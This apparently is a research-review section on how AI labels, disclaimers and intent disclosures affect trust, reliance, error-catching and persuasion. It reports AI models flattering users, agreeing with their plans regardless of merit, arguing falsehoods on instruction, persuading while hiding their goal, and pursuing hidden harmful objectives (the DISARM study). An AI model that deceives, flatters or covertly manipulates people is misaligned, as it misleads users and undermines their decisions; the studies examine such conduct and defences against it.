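People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not need to be personal, as in predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer a human if either condition fails.

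Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had dealt with an AI would respond more favourably than one who had dealt with a human about 44% of the time. The average is a poor guide to any one product, because responses varied with the domain and with the kind of AI the researchers described. Zehnle and colleagues also think that consumers' resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

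How a company describes its AI may also affect reliance. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants forecast city statistics with advice from a municipal decision-support system, an outside AI assistant or a human expert. The estimated weights on this advice were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, respectively. This suggests people may rely more on a specialised AI than a general one, but the margins of error are wide, and everyone saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks.

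The perceived capability in the meta-analysis can also differ from actual capability. Someone who last used a chatbot in 2023 may underrate a current one, and someone impressed by a chatbot's fluent writing may overrate its knowledge of local planning rules. A notice containing only the word "AI" corrects neither impression.

### The same health advice under different names

Health advice seems personal and high-stakes, so the meta-analysis suggests that an AI label should lower reliance on it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four exchanges, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone saw the same answers, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI.

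Participants rated the "doctor" answers as more reliable and more empathetic, though no easier to understand. In the second experiment, they were also more willing to follow them, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Saying that a doctor had worked with the AI did not remove the AI answers' disadvantage, although that description was the only accurate one. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers, and a physician had edited and checked them. Participants were therefore less willing to follow sound advice when told its true source than when told it came from a doctor.

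Participants in the second experiment could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. They did so 19.3% of the time if they thought a doctor ran it and 18.5% if they thought it was an AI. The margin of error for the difference is from about six points lower for the AI to about five points higher, so the experiment could have missed a modest aversion to AI. Saving a link also shows only interest in a service, and people may want to try an AI without intending to follow its advice.

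*AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) also found a preference for human experts. In the study, 1,059 people in Germany saw a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen that attributed the same accurate information to either a scientist or a chatbot. On seven-point scales, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness 5.64 and the chatbot's 5.11. They rated the information 5.38 when it was attributed to the scientist and 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot.

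Greussing and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because people often think of machines as more objective. But participants rated the scientist as more objective, which explained most of the difference in trust. The data are from February 2024, and participants read a finished chat without acting on it, so the result may not apply to people who ask today's chatbots their own questions.

In an earlier experiment with 508 people, the same team added a disclaimer that the quality of the chatbot's data was uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or credibility, and 55% of participants failed a question testing whether they remembered what they had read about the data.

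Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, varied both the source of health advice and whether it matched common sense. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 American adults advice from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point credibility scale, participants rated the nurse's advice 3.53, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. Some participants read advice that matched common sense and rated it 3.46. Others read accurate advice that went against common sense, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely, and rated it 3.12. How obvious the advice seemed therefore mattered about as much as its source.

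Both kinds of advice were accurate, so participants who doubted the surprising kind trusted it too little. The gap was the same whoever gave the advice, and it was wider for chest pain than for diet. If an AI label makes people think harder about an answer, and they judge it mainly by whether it sounds right, they may reject the advice that would teach them the most.

The label's effect also varied with people's attitudes to health care. Participants who were sceptical of doctors and confident that they could manage their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. There was no such difference for the human nurse or ChatGPT. The correlation was weak (0.18), but it means an AI label can raise the standing of advice among people already sceptical of doctors.

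All three of these teams compared an AI with a human expert, whereas a disclosure rule adds a label to a message that had none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) also compared labelled with unlabelled advice. The study presented the same financial advice in the style of an AI, a financial planner and an online forum to 285 people, with correct labels, wrong labels or none.

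Correct labels made little difference, because participants already preferred the planner's style without them. Correctly labelled advice scored about the same as unlabelled advice on nine of the ten ratings, and higher on the tenth, which was how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Wrong labels had a larger effect, as participants thought the AI-style advice was better overall, and a better fit, when the label attributed it to someone else, most clearly when that person was a financial expert. A truthful label may therefore protect people from a false claim of expertise without much changing how they judge honest, unlabelled advice. The experiment averaged fewer than a hundred people per group, so it could have missed small effects.

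### Preferring the AI without following it

Most of these experiments on health and money measured opinions, which can change without behaviour changing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's choice. Some decided alone. Others stated a provisional amount, then discussed it by text with either OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and the researchers truthfully told them which beforehand. The analysis covers 572 people, about 150 of whom were advisers.

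Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human advisers, and found its advice more convincing and of higher quality. But the amounts they donated did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The formula for weight on advice helps explain this. Rearranged, it becomes

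final − initial = weight on advice × (advice − initial)

so advice close to what someone already plans to do cannot change their decision much, however much they trust it. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. Suppose someone planned to give £30 and the adviser suggested £36. They would add £1.80 with a weight of 0.30 and £2.70 with a weight of 0.45. The difference is 90p, far too small for this experiment to detect.

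The AI also tended to agree with people, affirming the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it moved towards the user's view. Participants who thought their adviser agreed with them also found the adviser less manipulative. Someone who trusts an AI because it agrees with them may report high trust but learn almost nothing from it.

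The experiment does not rule out an effect of the AI on donations. The AI group gave £4.60 less on average than people who decided alone, with a margin of error from about £10 less to £1 more. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the word "AI", because the AI behaved very differently from the human advisers, writing about 525 words per conversation compared with their 65. And because there is no correct amount to give to charity, the results cannot show whether anyone's reliance was well calibrated.

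Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive them. Everyone who talked to the AI believed it was one. The main results were the same among those who believed they had talked to a human, but the doubt shows that people may not accept a truthful statement about who they are talking to.

In Reis and colleagues' experiment, people rated the AI lower but were about as likely to save the link to it. In this one, they rated it higher but donated no more. Trust reported in surveys is therefore weak evidence about reliance, whether or not it falls after disclosure.

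### Why the change may not be a correction

Telling people that an adviser is an AI can therefore make them rely on it more or less, depending on the task, their expertise and their experience with AI. Regulators cannot assume that the change will be in the right direction. By the earlier formula, it improves people's accuracy only if they accept more advice from an AI that is better than they are, or less from one that is worse.

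Even an accurate belief about AI can lead people to rely on it too little. Take the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time and a user who is right half the time, and suppose a human tax adviser is right 90% of the time. A user who learns that their tax adviser is an AI may correctly conclude that it is less reliable than a professional, and accept 80% of its advice instead of 90%. If they use their own judgement for the rest, their accuracy falls from 77% to 74%, because they compared the AI with a professional instead of with themselves.

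If the same user can take the rejected questions to the human adviser, accuracy rises from 81% to 82%. The same notice may or may not help, depending on whether the user has someone better to ask.

Information about a system's accuracy is more directly useful than knowing that it is an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in several experiments, people relied more on a system when researchers described it as more accurate or let them see that it was. This information could help users decide how much to rely on a system overall, but it would not show them which answers are wrong.

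## Catching errors: whether knowing it is an AI makes people check

Telling people they are talking to an AI calibrates their trust only if they then reject more of its wrong answers than of its right ones. This is hard to test because researchers have to know which answers are wrong, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which they decided in advance when the adviser would be right. Participants adjusted how much they relied on the adviser when they learned how accurate it had been. Otherwise, they followed an adviser that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right.

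### An adviser with a track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published in November 2026 by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four of these experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants got about half right, which is no better than guessing.

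Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right in one group, right half the time in another and always wrong in a third. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

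In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% switched if their adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. The corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, so switching was easy. Experiment 3, with 420 students, made switching hard by using the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose who received feedback, and gave half the students a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

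| Experiment and form of advice | Told it was an AI? | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | No | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | No | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, hint | Yes | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, hint | Yes | No | 19% | 16% |

In every pair of rows, feedback produced a wide gap between the good adviser and the bad one, and there was no gap without feedback. In the fourth row the bad adviser did better than the good one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

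The students in the third row had correctly learned that their adviser had a good record. But when it was wrong on the last question, 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An adviser's record can't show whether it is right on a particular question.

### What participants knew about their adviser

In the conversations, participants heard only that they would talk to "an advisor". The instructions added that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically about what it said. This was effectively a disclaimer, and somewhat firmer than the one under most chat windows. Everyone received it, so the experiments can't show what difference it made, but it didn't stop 89% of participants in Experiment 2 from following an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row.

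Only the hints were labelled as coming from an AI. They appeared under the words "The LLM Assistant says:", and the instructions described them as coming from an experimental AI assistant. People followed hints less often than advice given in conversations, but this may be because the hints gave no reasons, rather than because of the label. The comparison relevant to calibration is between right and wrong hints. People who knew the hints came from an AI, but received no feedback, followed the always-wrong AI 16% of the time and the always-right one 19% of the time.

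Experiment 4 compared AI and human advisers among 263 American adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. Each person's adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant whom the researchers had asked to argue for an assigned answer, and its record was either perfect or half right. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had. Over all five questions, people with an AI adviser ended up with its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for people with a human adviser.

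When the researchers asked afterwards, 94% of the people advised by GPT-5 correctly said it was an AI. They could probably tell because its messages were about four times as long as a human's and arrived just as quickly. They would therefore have learned almost nothing new from a label, and any suspicion they had during the conversation did not stop them from following its advice. The people with human advisers provide a rough test of the effect of belief alone, because 53% of them wrongly thought they had been talking to an AI. This belief made no significant difference to how often they switched (51% and 47%).

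GPT-5 used much more mathematics and flattery in its arguments than the human advisers did, so its advantage does not show that people prefer advice from machines. But a good record did help the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, 90% of people followed the AI after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

Across the experiments, people needed evidence of accuracy to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Knowing the source, which is all a label tells them, was not enough.

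### Recognising a false argument

Even if a label prompts people to look harder, they still have to recognise the mistake. People in the conversations could sometimes do so, but mainly when they already knew the answer.

Jones, Wong and colleagues combined the first and last questions from all four experiments to compare how persuasive the AI was when arguing for the truth and for a falsehood. The difference was about one percentage point among people who had been 50% sure of their original answer. It was about 17 points among people who had been 90% sure, mostly because those who were confidently right were harder to persuade. But participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, where they are least able to spot a mistake.

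On the last question of Experiment 4, the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong, so over-reliance and under-reliance can be calculated separately.

| Adviser | Switched to a wrong answer (over-reliance) | Rejected a right answer (under-reliance) | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 63% | 22% | about 58% |
| Human | 33% | 35% | about 66% |

The final column averages the share of people who accepted right advice and the share who refused wrong advice. The average is (78 + 37) / 2 = 57.5 for the AI and (65 + 67) / 2 = 66 for humans. People with a human adviser turned down more good advice but still finished more accurate, because their advisers were bad at defending false answers. The AI's smaller gap between true and false answers could partly be chance, since the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. If it is real, a better arguer is harder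 to catch, and telling people to look closely at its arguments will help less.

GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up a false position under questioning, but this clue to an error may already be disappearing. On the questions used in Experiment 4, GPT-4.5 had done so in 4.6% of the earlier conversations in which it argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

Catching false claims also did little to stop people from following the adviser later. In the first four questions of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, people switched answers 53% of the time if the adviser was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right. Although they resisted many of the false claims, they followed both advisers equally on the fifth question. The researchers suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was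 unreliable. Their stated opinions changed more than their behaviour. In Experiment 1, people rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still followed it.

### What disclaimers do

A disclaimer comes closer than an identity disclosure to telling people what they need to know, because it mentions errors. In the sunscreen experiment by Greussing and colleagues, a notice about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect. The experiment was large enough to have a 92% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and the observed differences were about 0.14 for trust in the chatbot and 0.12 for the credibility of its answer. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more than the notice. The notice still had no significant effect after the researchers dropped everyone who had failed the question about the data,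 so inattention does not fully explain the result.

The chatbot's information was correct, though, so a disclaimer that worked would only have made people doubt good advice. To learn whether a disclaimer improves judgement, researchers have to give people both right and wrong answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested how 400 people used AI advice. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. They answered before and after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a bonus for accuracy both times. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and chose between them at random. A control group saw plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that implied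 the answer without stating it.

The interventions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. They mostly failed to help people choose when to rely on the model, and participants' confidence tended to rise more after a wrong choice than after a right one. By the accuracy formula given earlier, this kind of general wariness improves accuracy only when the AI is worse than the person.

The disclaimer improved the match between reliance and the quality of the advice only on the LSAT questions. This is likely because someone who doubts an answer to a logic question can reread the passage and test the argument, while someone estimating a number of jellybeans can't count the ones hidden behind others. If so, a disclaimer helps when people are able to check the advice and only need a prompt to do it.

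Other tests of general warnings are no more encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. It focuses on advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant. In one study it describes, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, a countermeasure focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

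### Who checks, and when

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let participants look things up, which quizzes usually don't allow. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a web search button next to it. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer is a tigress from Champawat in India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Participants could use any website or other chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. They all knew the answers on the screen came from a chatbot.

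Participants knew they were using an AI, but whether its answer was right had no significant effect on whether they questioned it further, opened another AI tool or visited a website. Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit a website, but the researchers measured trust at the end, when people who had caught errors may already have lost some.

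Participants also said how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. Believing a question was too hard for it strongly reduced agreement with its answer, about equally whether the answer was right or wrong. Overall, this slightly lowered accuracy. Telling people they are talking to an AI would probably have the same effect if it only reminded them of AI's limits.

Participants who said they knew more about chatbots were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. Each extra standard deviation of self-rated knowledge raised their odds of a correct answer in those cases by about half, and did not significantly lower them when the chatbot was right. These participants didn't check more often, so they were probably better at judging what they read. A label could help such people when they hadn't realised an answer came from an AI, because they would then know to apply their knowledge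 of chatbots.

Half the participants also had a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When it was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high as for the neutral version. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly the same size and just missed significance, so warmth seems to have raised agreement whether or not the chatbot was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues found that an AI was more likely to change someone's answer if its opening message included flattery, though they did not assign flattery at random.

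Incentives have a clearer effect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, designed questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never said they didn't know, whether they requested the advice or it appeared automatically. They answered more questions than people without AI but were right about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less, answered more accurately and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without the AI. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether the incentives would also have made people reject good advice.

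### Cues that point at the error

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance from scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it), which researchers often confuse with reliance. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, checked badly, or found the error and used the answer anyway.

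Their comparison of cues is still useful. Source citations and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers, probably because both make checking easier. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Cues tended to help more when they pointed more closely to the doubtful part of an answer, which a general warning doesn't do. Few of these studies involved an adviser that really spoke for an organisation, and people may trust an airline's chatbot more because it carries the airline's name.

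Evidence of a system's accuracy also helps to some extent. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with the help of an AI. Those who were told its accuracy did better with its advice than they had alone, while the others did not improve significantly. When the AI performed poorly, knowing its accuracy led people to rely on it less, so they avoided being misled.

Seeing mistakes has a similar but weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

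If the tool kept failing at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. Bids fell by six cents while the value fell by 20, so people adjusted in the right direction but by less than a third of the full amount. Those who had seen the best tool also bid far below its value. This looks like under-reliance, though they had to write the instructions for each diagram themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because they would make the tool seem unpredictable, but the difference was about a cent and not significant.

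As in algorithm aversion, mistakes made people less willing to use the tool. But here people relied too little on the better tool, and their bids fell too little from the better tool to the worse one.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the Commission's claim would take people who don't know whether their adviser is an AI, tell a random half that it is, and give both halves a mixture of right and wrong answers. No published experiment seems to have done this. The advice experiments in the previous section changed the label but kept the quality of the answer the same, and the experiments in this section changed the quality but told everyone the same thing about the source.

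A few studies come close. Like the financial advice study by Kapadia and colleagues, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) varied the label and the style of the advice but not its accuracy. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged fallacious arguments in comments labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. The labels biased their judgements, and greater familiarity with AI did not protect them. Participants trusted comments labelled as purely AI-written less than those labelled as written by a human with AI help. The fourth step requires readers to examine the argument, but these results suggest that they use the label as a shortcut instead.

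The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a label makes people reject ten more wrong answers in every hundred and leaves their response to right answers unchanged. With *n* answers in each of the four groups (labelled or unlabelled, right or wrong) and acceptance near 50%, the standard error of this difference is about √(1/n). An 80% chance of detecting it requires

2.8 × √(1/n) = 0.10

so *n* is 784, or about 3,100 answers in total. If only a third of participants had taken the AI for a person, and the label changed nothing for the rest, the effect would shrink to 3.3 points and the experiment would need about 28,000 answers. Each participant could answer many questions, so this is affordable, but it is far more than most studies of disclosure have collected.

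### From quizzes to ordinary use

The quizzes differ from ordinary use in ways that could overstate or understate over-reliance. Jones, Wong and colleagues did not pay for correct answers, banned outside sources and told the AI to defend falsehoods as persuasively as it could, all of which probably exaggerates over-reliance. Their AI was wrong every time, while real chatbots are usually right and don't normally set out to mislead. People with money at stake may also check more, as the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment did.

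But feedback was much better in the quizzes than it usually is elsewhere. Participants learned the right answer within seconds, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on diet or a career may wait years for a result, and then can't tell how much the advice contributed. Errors are also rarer outside the quizzes. If a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and the user finds out the truth about one answer in ten, the user will discover an average of one error in every 200 answers. The user may reasonably come to trust the chatbot without ever learning which subjects it gets wrong.

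In the real chats that Biswas and Lin analysed, users knew they were talking to an AI, and questioning was concentrated in a minority of conversations, much as checking was among Yazan and colleagues' participants. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers, compared with 28.7% across all exchanges.

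Scepticism also varied by subject, with 14.0% of conversations about technical help falling into that most sceptical tenth, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. One possible reason is that users learn within minutes that a program doesn't run, but may never notice a wrong date in an essay. Chatbots also rarely made checking easy. In 31.9% of the exchanges the chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address that the user could open.

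## Persuasion: disclosing identity and disclosing purpose

Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so persuasion researchers measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions. In most experiments, an AI label has made little difference to the size of that shift. Telling people that the chatbot is trying to change their minds roughly halves its effect, though that doesn't show they judge its arguments any better.

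### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with an intent disclosure among 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the AI Act's disclosure duty took effect. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, chatted for two to six rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the policy with facts and evidence without revealing its goal.

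One group saw no notice. A second had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with an AI label, then saw banners above and below the chat throughout. The third saw the same card with the chatbot's purpose and instructions added, and its banners also mentioned the purpose. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

| Notice | People | Average move towards the chatbot's position | Correctly recalled the notice |
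|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points | – |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points | 97.8% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points | 79.1% |

After adjusting for initial attitudes, the researchers estimated that the label changed persuasion by just 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant. A non-significant result alone is weak evidence that a label does nothing, because in a small enough experiment even a label that halved persuasion might not produce a significant difference.

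Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the label matters little. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. They then tested whether the true effect could be a fall of at least 3.7 points, or a rise of at least 3.7. The standard error was 1.23 points, so the distance from the estimate to the nearer bound, in standard errors, was

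(3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 = 2.96

If the true effect were exactly 3.7 points, an estimate this far below it would occur only about 0.16% of the time, so the researchers could reject both possibilities. A bound of 3.7 points is fairly generous, at 29% of the shift without a notice, but the data would also have passed the test with bounds of 2.1 points, or about a sixth of that shift.

The likely explanation for the result is that the label told people nothing new. In the group without a notice, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label they had never seen. By the earlier formula, a label can have almost no effect here. Inattention can't explain the result, because nearly everyone who was shown the label remembered it.

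### When people might think it is human

The experiment can't show how a label affects people who would otherwise have taken the AI for a person. Gallegos and colleagues come closer to testing this, because only 31% of their participants thought that an unlabelled message came from an AI. In July 2024, they showed 1,601 Americans messages written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes.

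The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. An AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (margin of error −1.73 to +1.96). Messages labelled as written by a human policy expert moved people about one point further than those labelled as AI-written, but this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, and 39% of people take an unlabelled message for human, an AI label would reduce persuasion by only 0.4 points. Older participants, however, reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

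Disclosure could have a different effect in conversations than in written messages, since people might argue differently with a machine than with a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 participants talk with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief that each participant held. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

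The statistical comparison favoured, by more than 500,000 to 1, a model that left out the partner's identity. That figure overstates the evidence about identity, because the rejected model also included the chatbot's tone and several combinations of factors, and the comparison penalised them all together. The disguise was also imperfect. In the "expert" group, 45% of people described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

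Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference in the same kind of debate about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person, such as a journalist. The researchers had expected the AI to do better because people would see it as neutral, but participants saw it as less neutral than the human.

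The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They had similar initial beliefs to the other participants but may have been harder to persuade, so the six-point gap could be an overestimate. A real label would also have a smaller effect than the full gap, because it would only inform users who had taken the chatbot for a person. If a third of users had done so, a label would reduce the average correction by about two points, leaving people more confident in a conspiracy theory.

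### Why purpose makes a difference

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with a theory from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argue that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. They can use it only if they recognise the attempt. The word "AI" doesn't help them recognise it, because an AI may be answering as neutrally as it can or campaigning for a client.

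The participants' answers fit this explanation. Those who had seen the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them, while the label alone did not raise awareness. They also argued back more: 15.5% used a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt" in their chat messages, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label. They were hardly any angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they were not leaving early.

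About a fifth of them did not recall the intent disclosure. The researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

A notice may reduce persuasion without naming the chatbot's goal. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a general warning that language models make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced persuasion by 48%. In one experiment, some people also learned which position the chatbot would defend. Persuasion fell by 3.5 points in that group and by 3.2 points with the general warning alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

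The general warning still gave people much more information than an AI label does, because it raised the possibility of a hidden purpose. But it also mentioned errors, as an ordinary disclaimer would, and that may explain some of the effect.

### What disclosure costs the sponsor

People who saw the intent disclosure rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than those who saw the label. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to support penalties against the organisation behind it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, whereas the label alone produced no such reaction.

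A health ministry that used a chatbot to explain a vaccination programme would face the same loss of persuasiveness and goodwill as a lobbyist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry that people may transfer their irritation to the cause. This loss also gives sponsors a reason not to disclose, much as the lender had with its bot. Few sponsors are likely to volunteer as much detail about their intent as the experiment disclosed.

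### Exposing tactics during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) introduces an interface called DISARM that tells people which replies to watch out for, which an intent disclosure at the start can't do. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful objective, such as steering someone who wanted help with money towards high-risk decisions. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but about half used DISARM.

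After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted the conversation to warn users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a tag under each manipulative reply to identify the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who opened the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Because the chatbot was promoting something harmful, less persuasion was an improvement. Users of the interface also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 for those without it.

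The researchers then told everyone about the hidden objective and asked them to rate the advice again. People who had used the interface still rated the advice lower than the other group on all five measures, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations, which suggests that trust depended on more than what people knew. Perhaps people who see the manipulation as it happens never accept the advice, while those who learn of it afterwards have already accepted some of it. The second rating came within the same half-hour study, so it can't show whether the difference lasts for days.

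Talking to a manipulative chatbot reduced trust in AI assistants in general, with or without the warnings. The interface made the drop larger on only one of four measures, the belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind.

DISARM could label tactics reliably only because the researchers controlled the chatbot. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded the tactic it was about to use, and the interface displayed it. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. A real product would have to rely on the text, so it would miss some manipulation and put warnings on honest replies. The experiment didn't measure how much good advice people would reject because of false alarms, since everyone in it talked to a manipulative chatbot.

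### Where a purpose notice can fail

The company or campaign that writes a chatbot's instructions may lie when it discloses their purpose. A fraudster who leaves off an AI label will not write an honest intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A school or a public campaign can give a general warning, like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, without the sponsor's cooperation. But the warning would apply equally to honest and manipulative chatbots, so it can't help people tell which they are using.

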